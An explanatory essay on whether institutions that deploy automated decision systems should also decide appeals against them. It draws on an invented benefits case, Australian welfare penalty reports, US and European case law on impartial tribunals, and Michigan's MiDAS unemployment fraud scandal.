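# When the operator of an AI system also decides appeals against it

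## What it means for an institution to judge its own system's errors

Many public agencies and companies use software to make decisions about people, or to prepare decisions that an employee then signs. A benefits agency may match its records against tax data and stop payments, a health insurer may screen requests for treatment, and a social media platform may remove posts that a program has marked as abusive. The institution that uses such a system is its deployer, whether or not it built the software. When the person affected objects, the objection usually goes first to the deployer. The institution that runs the system then also decides whether the system was wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the old legal principle that nobody should judge their own case.

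### A stopped benefit

In an invented case, Helen Marsh works in a school kitchen and earns £800 a month. She also receives a housing benefit, which her local agency pays to people who earn less than £1,200 a month. A payroll fault leaves her without wages in January and February, and in March her employer pays all three months at once. Every month the agency's software compares the benefit rolls with employers' pay reports, using no machine learning, only a comparison of two numbers. Her reported pay for March is £2,400, so the software stops her benefit on 3 April. Stopping the benefit is the first decision, meaning the one the system made or shaped before anyone contests it.

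Helen receives a letter with a one-line explanation saying that her income exceeds the limit. She phones, then sends in a form with her payslips, which goes to a clerk in the agency's review unit. The clerk can see the pay report and the limit. Neither she nor anyone else in her unit can see how the program treats late wages. But the agency's regulations require staff to count late wages in the months when the person earned them, and on that basis Helen earned £800 in March. The clerk reverses the decision. Seven weeks after stopping the benefit, the agency restarts it and pays what it had withheld.

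It does not refund the £60 that Helen's bank charged her for an overdraft. She must file a separate compensation claim to get that money back, and another officer of the same agency will decide it. The clerk closes the file and has no duty to report the fault to the team that runs the software. The program treats late wages the same way in the next monthly run.

### Four functions

The agency had four roles in Helen's case. It operated the system, choosing the software, setting its rules and running it. It held most of the evidence: the pay report, the program's settings and the records of other claimants whose wages came late. Helen had only her payslips. The agency also decided the dispute, through the clerk, and paid for part of the error. Helen bore the bank charge and went seven weeks without the money. If the clerk had ruled against her, she would have borne the whole loss. The ruling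 therefore also decides who bears the loss, which gives the agency a stake in the outcome.

Separation of functions refers to rules that keep the people who decide disputes apart from those who operate a system, investigate or pay claims. How much there is to separate depends on the institution.

| Function | Benefits agency | Health insurer | Social media platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating the system | The agency, sometimes with another department that sets the policy | The insurer, often with a vendor's software | The platform |
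| Holding the evidence | The agency has the records and settings; the claimant has payslips or medical letters | The insurer has the claim file and its criteria; the patient's doctor has the medical notes | The platform has nearly everything, including comparable posts and how it treated them |
| Deciding the dispute | Agency staff, then often a tribunal | The insurer's appeals staff, then in some countries an independent medical reviewer | The platform's moderators or software, sometimes then an outside body |
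| Paying for an error | Public funds cover the missed benefit; the claimant carries other losses | The insurer pays for the treatment it had refused; the patient carries the delay | The platform restores the post at little cost; the user carries the lost audience or income |

Of the four functions, holding the evidence is the easiest to overlook, because a letter that gives a reason looks like evidence. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant whose lender cites a short credit history and high debts. She knows why the lender refused her, but to show that the refusal was wrong she would have to check the data, test whether different inputs change the result, and compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. The paper proposes a right to run such tests without seeing the inside of the model. With that right, Helen could have entered three months at £800. If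 the program had then continued her benefit, she would have known that its handling of late wages was the cause.

Real arrangements are less tidy than the table. In Australia, the Targeted Compliance Framework sets penalties for job seekers on income support who miss required tasks, such as job searches and appointments. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes who does what. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) administers the scheme. Its contracted employment service firms agree on tasks with each job seeker and record demerits for missed ones. Another agency, Services Australia, decides on financial penalties. Software does part of the work, so the decisions are part human and part machine.

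The evidence is just as scattered. The firms know each job seeker's history, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the records available to Services Australia appeared minimal and generic. In the third quarter of 2024, Services Australia found that about half of the people it assessed were not capable of meeting their requirements, and in some 60% of those cases the main reason was information the person had only just disclosed. The outcome therefore often depended on whether a job seeker could explain their circumstances to a stranger. DEWR itself reviewed the cases of 964 people whose support the two agencies had unlawfully cancelled, and decided which of them to recommend for compensation.

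### Kinds of review

The clerk who ruled on Helen's objection carried out an internal review, in which the deployer, or someone it employs or directs, reconsiders a first decision. An external review is carried out by a body outside the deployer, such as a tribunal, a court, an independent medical reviewer or a certified dispute body.

Reviewers also differ in the question they answer. In merits review, the reviewer decides what the right decision is, while in judicial review a court decides only whether the original decision was lawful. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes how this works in Australian administrative law. A merits reviewer considers the facts, the law and the policy, and can make a new decision. A court on judicial review can't make a new decision, but it can order the original decision-maker to decide again. If Helen had lost before the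 clerk and gone to a tribunal with merits powers, the tribunal could have restarted her benefit. A court might have held that the agency had applied the wrong rule, but it would then have sent the case back to the agency.

Reviews also differ in how much weight they give the first decision. In a fresh review (lawyers say "de novo"), the reviewer decides the case anew and gives the first decision no weight. Deference means giving it weight because of who made it. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. A clerk who opens a file, sees £2,400 on the screen and asks whether anything is wrong with that figure is starting from the software's answer, even if the regulations describe her review as a fresh one.

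### What a dispute can be about

A person appealing a decision may argue that the data were wrong, that the system applied the wrong rule, that a model drew the wrong conclusion, or that the deployer should not use the system at all. A reviewer who handles individual cases can usually address the first two complaints, but little else.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the example of a mortgage applicant whom a bank's automated system refuses because her debts are too high for her income. The data may be wrong because of a clerical error or an outdated record, or the rule may be wrong because it uses an incorrect formula for the debt-to-income ratio. For errors in the data, they recommend showing the applicant the record and asking her whether it is right.

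Errors in the rule are harder to judge, because the reviewer needs to know the correct rule from a source other than the system. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes one such error. Until April 2022, Australian law required officials to cancel the payment of a job seeker who reached the last stage of the penalty scheme without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate. The two agencies involved did not change their procedures or software. Once an officer had decided that the person had no reasonable excuse and recorded the failure, the program cancelled the payment immediately. A cancellation could therefore be unlawful even if the data about the person was accurate. Quality checks at both agencies missed the problem, and these cancellations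 continued until July 2024.

Disputes about a model's inference arise where the system predicts something it cannot observe. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that gives a vegan patient a high risk of chronic fatigue, since vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But this patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that has left him with too much iron. The data are right and the pattern holds for most people. If the model is 95% accurate, he has to show that he belongs to the other 5%. To do that, he needs to know a fair amount about both iron and the model.

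What evidence should persuade a deployer in such a case, by the deployer's own standards? Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, accept incorrect data, and also relevant facts that the model never took in, such as the dated drafts with which a student answers an accusation of cheating. Their other candidate is disagreement among equally good models. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, so a lender could have produced many models from the same data that perform about as well as the one it uses. Suppose that 70 out of 100 such models would refuse an applicant and 30 would approve her. Given the lender's own cut-off for acceptable risk, only one of those answers is correct. If refusal is correct, 30% of the models are wrong about her; if approval is correct, 70% are. A model drawn at random is therefore wrong about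 her with a probability of at least 30%. In general the lower bound is the smaller of the two shares:

P(error) ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

This assumes that the data about her are accurate and that the lender has no good reason to think its chosen model is better than the others. The smaller share can never exceed one half, so the figure better supports reconsidering the decision than reversing it.

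A clerk cannot run this test because she has only one model's output and cannot train the others. In a fresh review, she can still hear new evidence and replace the model's conclusion with her own. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, a set of recommendations from a workshop on US government systems, treats this as essential. For example, if the legal standard for a disability benefit is medical necessity, claimants must be able to present relevant factors that the automated process left out. Such a review can correct one case, but it does not show whether the model is wrong about other people in the same position.

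The clerk has even less power to resolve objections to using the system at all. Huang and Grote call whether its use is warranted the question of justification, and they distinguish it from contesting a decision. Justification concerns the model's record across everyone it affects, and the burden of proof lies with developers and deployers, whereas in an individual dispute the affected person has to find the error. Freiesleben and colleagues likewise set aside disputes over the deployer's norms. For example, a student might argue that her school accuses people on too low a probability of cheating. She is objecting to the school's policy, and she may be right even if the school followed it correctly. Bias against a group is also hard to see from one file, and Lyons and colleagues suggest third-party audits to look for it.

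Australia's "robodebt" scheme is the best-known example of the gap. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) recounts how the government for four years raised debts by simple automated matching of welfare payments and tax returns, and pressed people to prove that they owed nothing. Some went to the administrative appeals tribunal, which overturned their debts for reasons that applied to the whole system, but the government kept using the system. It conceded that the system was unlawful and agreed to refunds only after a class action.

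### Three common arrangements

The simplest arrangement is internal review only. Platforms long worked this way, when they offered review at all. In Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, cited by Lyons and colleagues, 230 had appealed against a moderation decision, and many of them reported that they had no instructions or never got an answer. Public bodies can have similar gaps within a larger appeals system. The Commonwealth Ombudsman notes that Australian job seekers cannot appeal against the capability assessment that can lead to financial penalties, or against the five demerits that lead to that assessment.

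More often, at least in government, the agency reviews its own decision first and an outside body can review it afterwards. Australian welfare penalties work this way, with the Administrative Review Tribunal above the agency, but people may not find out that they can go to it. In its template letter, Services Australia described the letter as a notice of a decision under social security law. That phrase meant the recipient could go to the tribunal, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman observed that the letter did not explain this and that the information about review was in small print at the end.

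In the remaining arrangement, the deployer funds an outside body to decide appeals. In the United States, health insurers generally pay the fees of the independent medical reviewers who hear appeals against their refusals. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, finances its Oversight Board through a trust. The deployer does not employ the people who decide, but it does fund them, so their independence depends largely on who appoints them and whether the deployer can withdraw the money.

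A 2019 Australian government consultation offers some evidence of which arrangement people expect. It sought views on a set of ethical principles for AI, one of which called for an efficient process to challenge "the use or output of the algorithm". Lyons and colleagues read the 116 published responses and analysed the 65 that mentioned contesting, appeals or remedies. Most of these respondents envisaged challenging an algorithm much as they would a human decision, through complaints procedures, ombudsmen, tribunals and courts, with an emphasis on human reviewers. Few asked whether those routes would suit software.

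The idea that internal review should come first has narrower support in the study. The Law Council of Australia, the national body for the legal profession, proposed that challenges to public decisions go to internal review, then an independent regulator, then judicial review, and that challenges to private decisions go to internal dispute resolution and then a regulator. This order follows existing Australian practice. Supporters of internal review argued that the deployer is likely to be in the best position to reverse its own decision. Many respondents also wanted independent oversight, and Adobe pointed out that even internal review could be a burden for small firms.

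Universities and companies wrote most of the submissions, and some of those companies would run such reviews themselves. The study is therefore a better guide to what academics and likely deployers had in mind in 2019 than to what claimants want. Lyons and colleagues suspect that the result is partly due to people falling back on procedures they already know. One submission, from Deakin University, went beyond familiar procedures and suggested that people who want to challenge an algorithm's design might need new institutions to do so.

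## When the law allows one body to decide and then review

The principle that nobody should judge their own case (*nemo iudex in sua causa*) appears in the Corpus Juris Civilis, a compilation of Roman law some 1,500 years old (Orth, 2023). It is easy to apply to a judge who is also a party to the lawsuit, but harder to apply to an institution with hundreds of employees, most of whom have never heard of the case. If it covered the institution as a whole, Helen Marsh's agency could not have corrected its own mistake, and she would have had to take three payslips to a court.

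English judges once applied the rule against judging one's own case to an institution. In the early seventeenth century, the College of Physicians in London could fine and imprison people who practised medicine without its licence. In *Bonham's Case* (1610), Chief Justice Edward Coke objected that the college's officers were acting as judges, ministers and parties at once. The college kept part of the fines, but Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, points out that the money presumably went to its treasury and not to the officers who judged the case, and that Coke objected at least as much to the college's power to imprison, which earned it nothing.

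Many modern agencies make rules, investigate breaches of them and decide the resulting cases. Much of this would be unlawful on Coke's reasoning, but courts have decided case by case which combinations of roles are too risky. Their decisions depend mostly on financial interests, on what the reviewer did earlier in the case, and on whether anyone independent can examine the facts afterwards.

### When the judge's town keeps the fines

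North College Hill, Ohio, was a village of 1,104 people in a county of more than half a million. In the 1920s, state law let its mayor try people from anywhere in the county, without a jury, for breaking the ban on alcohol. The state and the village split the fines. The mayor also collected costs from everyone he convicted and got nothing for an acquittal. Between May and December 1923, his court took more than $20,000 in fines, and he earned $696.35 on top of his salary. When a majority of the village's voters signed a petition against the arrangement, he replied that he would keep the court going if the village needed the money.

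The mayor fined a man named Tumey $100 for possessing liquor and ordered him to stay in jail until he paid. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment in *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927). It held that the $12 in costs the mayor stood to gain was enough to violate due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The test was whether the arrangement offered "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge" to convict on too little evidence, so the justices did not ask whether the money had actually influenced this mayor. The arrangement violated due process even though some mayors would resist the temptation. The Court also objected to the village's share of the fines, because the mayor was responsible for the village's finances.

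In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the mayor of another Ohio village received no share of the fines, but his court produced between 37% and 51% of the village's revenue in each year from 1964 to 1968. The police chief testified that he charged people under village ordinances instead of state law whenever he could, which sent the fines to the village rather than the county. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a mayor responsible for the village's finances might be tempted to maintain that revenue.

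Ohio replied that anyone the mayor convicted could have a new trial in another court. The majority rejected this too. It saw nothing to suggest that the prospect of reversal would weaken the mayor's incentive to convict, and it held that a defendant was entitled to a neutral judge from the start. Two dissenters would have looked at each case separately. They were unwilling to assume that mayors in Ohio and similar officials in 16 other states would disregard their oaths.

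Both cases involved trials and fines, and even in that setting an institution's financial interest does not always disqualify the judge. In *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), the Court accepted convictions by the mayor of Xenia because his connection to the city's finances was too remote. He was only one of five city commissioners and had little executive power. A clerk in a benefits agency looks more like the mayor of Xenia, since her salary is the same whichever way she rules and she does not manage the budget. A health insurer is closer to Monroeville because each refusal it upholds saves it money, and in *Metropolitan Life v. Glenn* (2008) the Court called a similar position a conflict of interest.

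### Earlier involvement in the same case

A reviewer with no financial stake may still have made up her mind beforehand. *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned how New York City stopped welfare payments. A caseworker who doubted a recipient's eligibility discussed it with them, then recommended termination to a supervisor. If the supervisor agreed, the city sent a letter, and the recipient could ask a more senior official for a written review. Recipients could get a hearing in person only after the payments had ended. The Supreme Court held that the hearing had to come first, because an eligible recipient might have nothing to live on while waiting for it.

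The Court also said that a welfare official who had dealt with some aspect of the case could run the hearing, but not one who had "participated in making the determination under review". The Constitution therefore required someone other than the original decision-maker, but that person could work in the same department.

Five years later, in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted a much closer combination of roles. Duane Larkin was a doctor who performed abortions in Milwaukee. Wisconsin's medical examining board, made up of practising physicians, held a closed hearing to investigate him. It then scheduled another hearing to decide whether he had practised under a different name, split fees and let an unlicensed doctor operate, and whether to suspend his licence. A lower court stopped the board because it thought the board could not fairly rule on charges that came out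 of its own investigation, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed.

The justices presumed that people who decide cases are honest. To overcome that presumption, Larkin had to show that, given "psychological tendencies and human weakness", the combination created too great a risk of bias. Showing that the board's members had already heard evidence against him was not enough. The Court noted that judges issue arrest warrants and later preside over the same person's trial. It also relied on an earlier case about the Federal Trade Commission, some of whose members had said that the cement industry's pricing system was illegal before they heard the case against it. The companies could still bring evidence and cross-examine witnesses at the hearing, so the commissioners' minds were not necessarily closed.

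Larkin had relied on *In re Murchison* (1955), in which a state judge questioned witnesses in secret, charged two of them with contempt and then convicted them himself. The Court distinguished that case because the judge had very likely drawn on his own impressions of the secret session, which the defence could not adequately test by cross-examination.

*Withrow* gives less support to internal review than it may seem. The board had investigated Larkin and found grounds for a charge, but it had not yet decided whether to suspend him, so it was not reviewing its own decision. In a footnote citing *Goldberg*, the Court observed that letting a decision-maker review its own earlier decisions raises problems that were absent from Larkin's case. US constitutional law is thus stricter about an official who decides and then reviews than about an agency that investigates and then decides. Even for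 the review, though, *Goldberg* requires only a different person, who can work for the same institution.

### A statute that separates staff but not their chiefs

Congress had by then gone further than the Constitution required. One purpose of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 was to stop the same person from acting as prosecutor and judge, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Wong Yang Sung v. McGrath* (1950), a deportation case. Under section 554(d), an agency employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not help decide that case or a factually related one, or advise whoever decides it, except as a witness or counsel in public proceedings. The employee who presides over the hearing may not work under an investigator or prosecutor.

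These limits do not apply to the agency itself or to the members of the body that heads it. Junior staff must keep apart, but they ultimately report to the same heads. *Participation of Senate-Confirmed Officials in Administrative Adjudication* (Gluth, Graboyes and Selin, 2024) describes agencies whose heads approve the start of a case and later hear the appeal from the judge who decided it. Courts have generally accepted this. Involving the heads has practical benefits, because they can keep decisions consistent, answer to elected politicians for the policy behind them, and learn from appeals how their own programmes are working. But many have no experience of deciding cases and leave after a short time, and some are too busy to decide them well.

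Section 554(d) has a second gap, which matters more for automated systems. It applies only where another statute requires the agency to decide on the record after a hearing, and Gluth and colleagues note that much of what agencies decide falls outside that category. Congress can also change which decisions are covered. In *Wong Yang Sung* the Court held that deportation hearings had to comply with the Act, and Congress exempted them before the end of the year. Section 554(d) would not normally cover a clerk who reconsiders a stopped benefit from a form and some payslips.

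Even in a formal hearing, the section might not apply to the people who run the software, because it covers investigating and prosecuting "in a case". If the manager who chose the income-matching program also advised Helen's reviewer, he could argue that he had neither investigated nor prosecuted in her case, and that he had never heard of her until she complained.

### When a later court can make up for a partial tribunal

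Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles people to have an independent and impartial tribunal determine their civil rights. The European Court of Human Rights accepts a first decision by an official who is not independent or impartial if a court with "full jurisdiction" can review it. In three British cases, "full jurisdiction" meant less than a power to decide everything again.

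In *Bryan v. United Kingdom* (1995), a local council ordered a farmer to demolish two brick buildings because he had no planning permission for them. He appealed to a planning inspector. The inspector was not independent under the Convention, because the minister who had appointed him could take the case away at any time, and the minister's own policies might be at issue. The farmer could appeal further to the High Court, but only on points of law. The European Court of Human Rights still found no violation. Planning was a specialised field, and the inspector had held a proper inquiry in which he had a duty to use his own judgment. In the High Court, the farmer no longer disputed the basic facts, and the court could have overturned findings that were irrational or had no evidence to support them.

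*Tsfayo v. United Kingdom* (2006) had the opposite outcome. Ms Tsfayo failed to renew her housing benefit in time, and to get the missing months paid, she had to show good cause for the delay. She testified that she first learned of any problem when her landlord tried to evict her for unpaid rent. A review board did not believe her and refused her claim. The board's members were councillors from the council that ran the benefit, and the council would have had to pay part of the cost if they had believed her.

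The Strasbourg court objected to the board's direct connection with one side of the dispute, and also to the kind of question it had decided. Whether Ms Tsfayo had a good excuse was a simple question of fact that required no special expertise and was not part of a wider policy judgment. The High Court could quash the board's decision for an error of law or a lack of evidence, but it could not hear Ms Tsfayo and decide for itself whether she was telling the truth. No independent person had therefore decided the question on which her claim depended. By the time of the ruling, Britain had replaced these boards with independent tribunals.

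In *Ali v. United Kingdom* (2015) the Court limited this ruling. Birmingham's council had a duty to house Ms Ali, a homeless mother, and offered her a home, which she refused. The council then said its duty had ended, which was lawful only if it had warned her in writing what a refusal would mean. She said she had never received the letter. A council officer reviewed the case and found that she had received it. She appealed to the county court, which could consider only points of law.

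The Court found no violation, although the case looks very much like *Tsfayo*. The letter was one of several matters the officer had to consider, and the scheme had to deal cheaply and fairly with many small cases. There were also some safeguards, as the reviewing officer had to be senior to the person who made the original decision, have had no part in it, and give reasons.

The distinction looks weak from Ms Ali's position. If she was right about the letter, the council still owed her a home, whatever anyone thought of the one it had offered. The judgment makes more sense as a ruling about cost. The judges were unwilling to make governments rehear witnesses in every small welfare dispute when an official had already looked into the facts with reasonable care.

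A court that can rule only on the law can therefore correct a decision that was not impartial if the dispute is about the law or nobody contests the basic facts. It can do much less when the outcome depends on whom to believe, because it has to start from the findings of the body whose impartiality is in doubt. If Helen's agency had decided that her payslips were forged, a court would have had to accept that finding unless it was irrational, whereas a tribunal with the power to review the merits could have examined the payslips itself.

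Systems that match records produce many such disputes, about whether a record belongs to the right person or whether a notice ever arrived. The American case *Ward* is stricter than any of the Strasbourg cases, because even a complete rehearing was not enough. But *Ward* concerned punishment, and the justices did not extend it to officials who hand out benefits.

### The case for combining the functions

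Vermeule calls the maxim a half-truth and thinks lawyers give it far too much weight. Impartiality is one good among several, and anyone designing an institution has to consider its drawbacks. In local tennis tournaments, for example, players call the lines themselves in the early rounds because finding referees for every match would be too expensive. Outsiders also tend to know less, since the people with a stake in a decision have the most reason to learn about it. Some rules that keep judges neutral, such as limits on making their own inquiries, also leave them less informed.

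There may also be no neutral outsider to turn to. Vermeule cites James Landis, who defended the New Deal agencies in the 1930s. Landis argued that judges had biases too, formed in an earlier period, and had used them to frustrate what Congress was trying to do. If he was right, moving decisions from an agency to a court would only exchange one bias for another.

A benefits agency has a strong case for reviewing its own decisions. Helen's clerk knew the regulation on late wages and needed only the payslips to apply it. A tribunal would have had to collect the agency's file first and might well have taken longer than seven weeks. An agency that handles thousands of reviews can apply the same reading of a rule in all of them. If the rule itself turns out to be unfair, the agency can often change it, which a tribunal usually can't. Separate reviewers also cost money that could have gone to claimants.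 Vermeule adds that there are other ways to guard against self-dealing. For example, the framers of the US Constitution let each house of Congress expel its own members, but required a two-thirds vote.

Some of these arguments apply poorly to appeals against an AI system. Tennis players can call their own lines because both of them do it, and each can answer a bad call with another. Vermeule himself calls this arrangement fragile. In a benefits dispute, only the agency makes the calls. A neutral outsider is also easier to find than in constitutional law, where whoever has the last word must rule on the limits of their own power. When a housing benefit is stopped, a government can usually find someone who neither runs the software nor manages the budget. In *Tumey*, the justices noted that Ohio had other judges with no interest in the fines.

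Ohio had also made a version of another of Vermeule's arguments, that self-interest gives officials the energy to do their jobs. Its lawyers told the Court that the state shared fines with villages to encourage them to enforce the law. The justices did not accept this as a reason to let someone who received a share of the fines judge offenders, though it may be a good reason to reward the people who catch them.

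The most serious argument for letting one body both decide and review is its expertise, but this argument only works if the body has that expertise. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) describes how Arkansas stopped sending nurses to assess how much home care disabled people needed and used an algorithm instead. The system reduced an amputee's care because he had "no foot problems". In court, officials admitted that they did not know how it worked. They and their contractors had missed errors that the claimants found, and often lacked the expertise to detect them.

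Calo and Citron conclude that agencies which automate in this way discard the expertise that justified giving them power. They don't object to software that adds to what an agency knows, and Arkansas may be an unusually bad case. But an agency can't use expertise to justify reviewing its own system if none of its reviewers could recognise an error in it. Many disputes, like Ms Tsfayo's, don't require expertise anyway.

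Vermeule recommends adding precautions against bias until the next one's drawbacks would outweigh its benefits. This is sensible, but it does not favour having one body decide and review in every case. An extra precaution is worth little where claimants can easily go on to an independent tribunal, but much more where the internal review is in practice their last.

### When no person made the first decision

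Most rules on who may review a decision assume that a human made it. *Goldberg* excludes an official who took part in the determination. The English regulations that applied to Ms Ali exclude anyone involved in the original decision, and US rules for employee benefit plans contain a similar exclusion. If an agency's program stops a benefit and no employee looks at the case, any clerk at the agency may review it because none of them took part, so the agency complies with the rule without having to do anything.

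The English requirement that a reviewer be senior to the original decision-maker is also hard to apply to an AI system, because a program has no rank. The requirement applies to reviews of decisions made by an officer, so read literally it might not cover a fully automated decision.

A literal reading of the law can even lead a court to find that no decision was made. In *Pintarich v. Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian tax official used software to produce a letter that appeared to waive the interest on a man's tax debt. He paid the sum in the letter, and the tax office later asked for the interest. Two of the three appeal judges held that there had been no decision to waive it, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. The third judge dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to automation. If a refusal produced by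 software is not a decision either, the person it affects may have nothing to appeal against.

The reason for excluding the first decision-maker is that people tend to defend their own decisions. Helen's clerk had no such motive, because she had not stopped the benefit. But her agency had chosen the program and was running it on every other claimant. If the clerk rules that the program handles late wages wrongly, her reasoning applies to everyone whose wages came late, and the agency may have to reopen all of their cases. When a caseworker misreads a payslip, a reviewer can correct the mistake without casting doubt on other cases. With the program, the clerk works for an institution that is committed to the first decision in a way that no single employee is.

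The presumption of honesty in *Withrow* does little to address this concern, because an honest reviewer may still have no way of telling that the program is wrong. If neither she nor the claimant can find out how the program reached its result, she is relying on something that nobody at the hearing can question. In that respect she is like the judge in *Murchison*, who relied on impressions that the defence could not test.

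When people and software share a decision, the usual rule against reviewing one's own decision may exclude the wrong person. In the Australian penalty scheme for job seekers, an officer decided that someone had no reasonable excuse, and the program then cancelled the payment. Sending the appeal to a different officer would have kept the first one from reviewing her own finding. But her finding was often not at fault. The cancellations were unlawful because nobody had considered whether they were appropriate. The people responsible for that were those who had left the procedures and software unchanged after Parliament amended the law.

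A legislature could exclude those people too, by barring anyone who chose, configured or runs the system from reviewing its decisions or supervising the reviewers. This need not be difficult in a large agency. The head of the agency would still be in charge of both the system and the reviewers, much as under section 554(d). To exclude the head as well, the law would have to treat the deployer itself as having made the first decision, and then no internal review could satisfy the rule.

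## Which wrong decisions ever reach a reviewer

Rules on who may review a decision matter only once somebody asks for a review. Helen Marsh asked for one, but another claimant with the same late wages might have moved house and never seen the letter, or read "income exceeds the limit" and assumed it was correct. He would have lost his benefit through the same fault, and no clerk would have looked at his file.

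People drop out at several points before their case is reviewed. Some never see the notice, and others see it but can't tell what they are accused of. Some miss the deadline or decide that the sum isn't worth the trouble. Many also have to complete an internal stage before anyone outside the deployer will hear their appeal. The law sets some of these conditions, but the deployer usually writes the letter, chooses how to send it and decides what to do about people who don't reply. In Michigan, such choices led to tens of thousands of fraud findings, and the state later re-examined them whether or not anyone had appealed.

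### How Michigan's software found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. The state's auditor found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had collected no fraud penalties for more than three years. This led the agency to hire contractors to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, according to Carr (2024) in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. MiDAS went live in October 2013. The software applied fixed if-then rules, and a judge of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in an *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*.

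MiDAS compared the wages employers reported for each quarter with the benefits each person had received. If an employer gave only a total for the quarter, the software divided it equally among the 13 weeks. Suppose a man earns $2,600 in the first four weeks of a quarter, loses his job and claims benefits for the other nine. The software credits him with $200 in every week, so he appears to have hidden earnings in the nine weeks when he earned nothing. The agency's consultants, CSG, had recommended this method for use when the employer didn't respond and the claimant gave no credible figures.

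Fraud under Michigan law also requires intent, which a comparison of records can't establish. The agency tried to establish it with a questionnaire, which the same court describes in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*. The agency asked claimants whether they had deliberately given false information, and then "Why do you believe you were entitled to benefits?", with eight possible answers. Three of those answers led to a finding of intentional fraud, even if the claimant had denied giving false information. One of the three was "I needed the money", which an honest person who has just lost a job might well tick. Failing to answer also led to a fraud finding.

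Employees could carry out most of these steps by hand, and the agency later estimated that full automation might account for only about 14.8% of the findings. But employees followed the same rules as the software, so one who recorded that no reply had arrived would reach the same finding MiDAS would have reached overnight. CSG had advised that the software should only recommend decisions for an examiner to review, but even then, an examiner who disagreed with a recommendation would have needed a manager's approval.

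### Who found out in time

The questionnaire was a claimant's only chance to respond before the agency decided. People who had chosen paperless contact received a generic email that told them to check their online account and did not mention fraud. The others received a letter at their last known address. MiDAS searched six years of past claims, so many of the people contacted had long since stopped drawing benefits and had little reason to check an account. The agency did not verify addresses. When letters came back as undeliverable, the software kept sending more to the same address.

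The agency's previous questionnaire had given claimants some facts about the allegation and warned them that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding. The new one did neither, although CSG had recommended making both points clearer. Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 by post. The US Department of Labor later examined a set of these cases and found that most of the fraud findings were based on an unreturned questionnaire.

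After the finding, the agency sent two notices with the same title and form number, often with different case numbers, and neither mentioned the other. The first gave the reason for the alleged overpayment. In the second, the agency accused the claimant of deliberately misleading it, without explaining why it thought so. In a third document, it demanded repayment, interest of 1% a month and a penalty of twice the overpayment, or four times if the overpayment was $500 or more. Patti Jo Cahoo, who later sued, received a demand for $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380.

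She had 30 days to protest. The notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause, and many people learned of their debts only after the deadline. By then the agency could take their tax refunds and part of their wages. According to the court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, if they called the collections department to ask about an appeal, staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because the agency did not transfer calls between its toll-free numbers.

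Some claimants were careless too. Cahoo admitted that she had deleted the agency's emails and left its letters unread because she was no longer claiming benefits. Kristen Mendyk had moved without updating her address, and said she first heard of the fraud findings when she tried to claim again in 2017. By then the state had taken $5,983.71 from her. She admitted misreporting her wages but said it was a mistake. People often ignore letters about a benefit they no longer receive, and the agency treated ignoring them as proof of intent to defraud.

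On paper, anyone who protested in time could ask the agency to reconsider, then appeal to an administrative law judge, who could also rehear the case, then to an appeals commission and finally to a state court. A federal appeals court relied on this sequence in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2023, published by FindLaw) when it held that two agency supervisors were immune from a suit by four claimants, all of whom had stopped receiving benefits before MiDAS flagged them. The agency had sent each claimant notices months or years before it took any money, and no clearly established law required it to do more. The court did not decide whether the notices were constitutional.

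### What Michigan found when it looked again

Claimants sued state officials in April 2015 in *Zynda v. Arwood*, and the agency stopped its automatic fraud findings that August. The director said staff had warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. In September the Department of Labor told her that software was not allowed to make such findings, and she replied that her staff had found no such limit in the rules. In November the department concluded that Michigan had violated federal law.

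The state's first review found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) applies this figure to all of the more than 50,000 cases that MiDAS had flagged, but InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* applies it only to findings that no human had reviewed. The narrower reading fits the other numbers better, because 93% of 50,000 would be 46,500, and the state had confirmed a little over 20,000 false findings at that point.

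A person wrongly found to have committed fraud may still have owed money. Mendyk, for one, had been overpaid. Under the February 2017 settlement of *Zynda*, the agency suspended collection and agreed to review the findings. Its examiners reversed every finding that rested on a failure to reply. These findings lacked evidence, but a few of the people cleared may have lied.

Not everyone learned the result of even this second look. The agency had already reconsidered Mendyk's case in 2016, after the federal review, but it mailed the result to an address where she no longer lived, and the letter came back.

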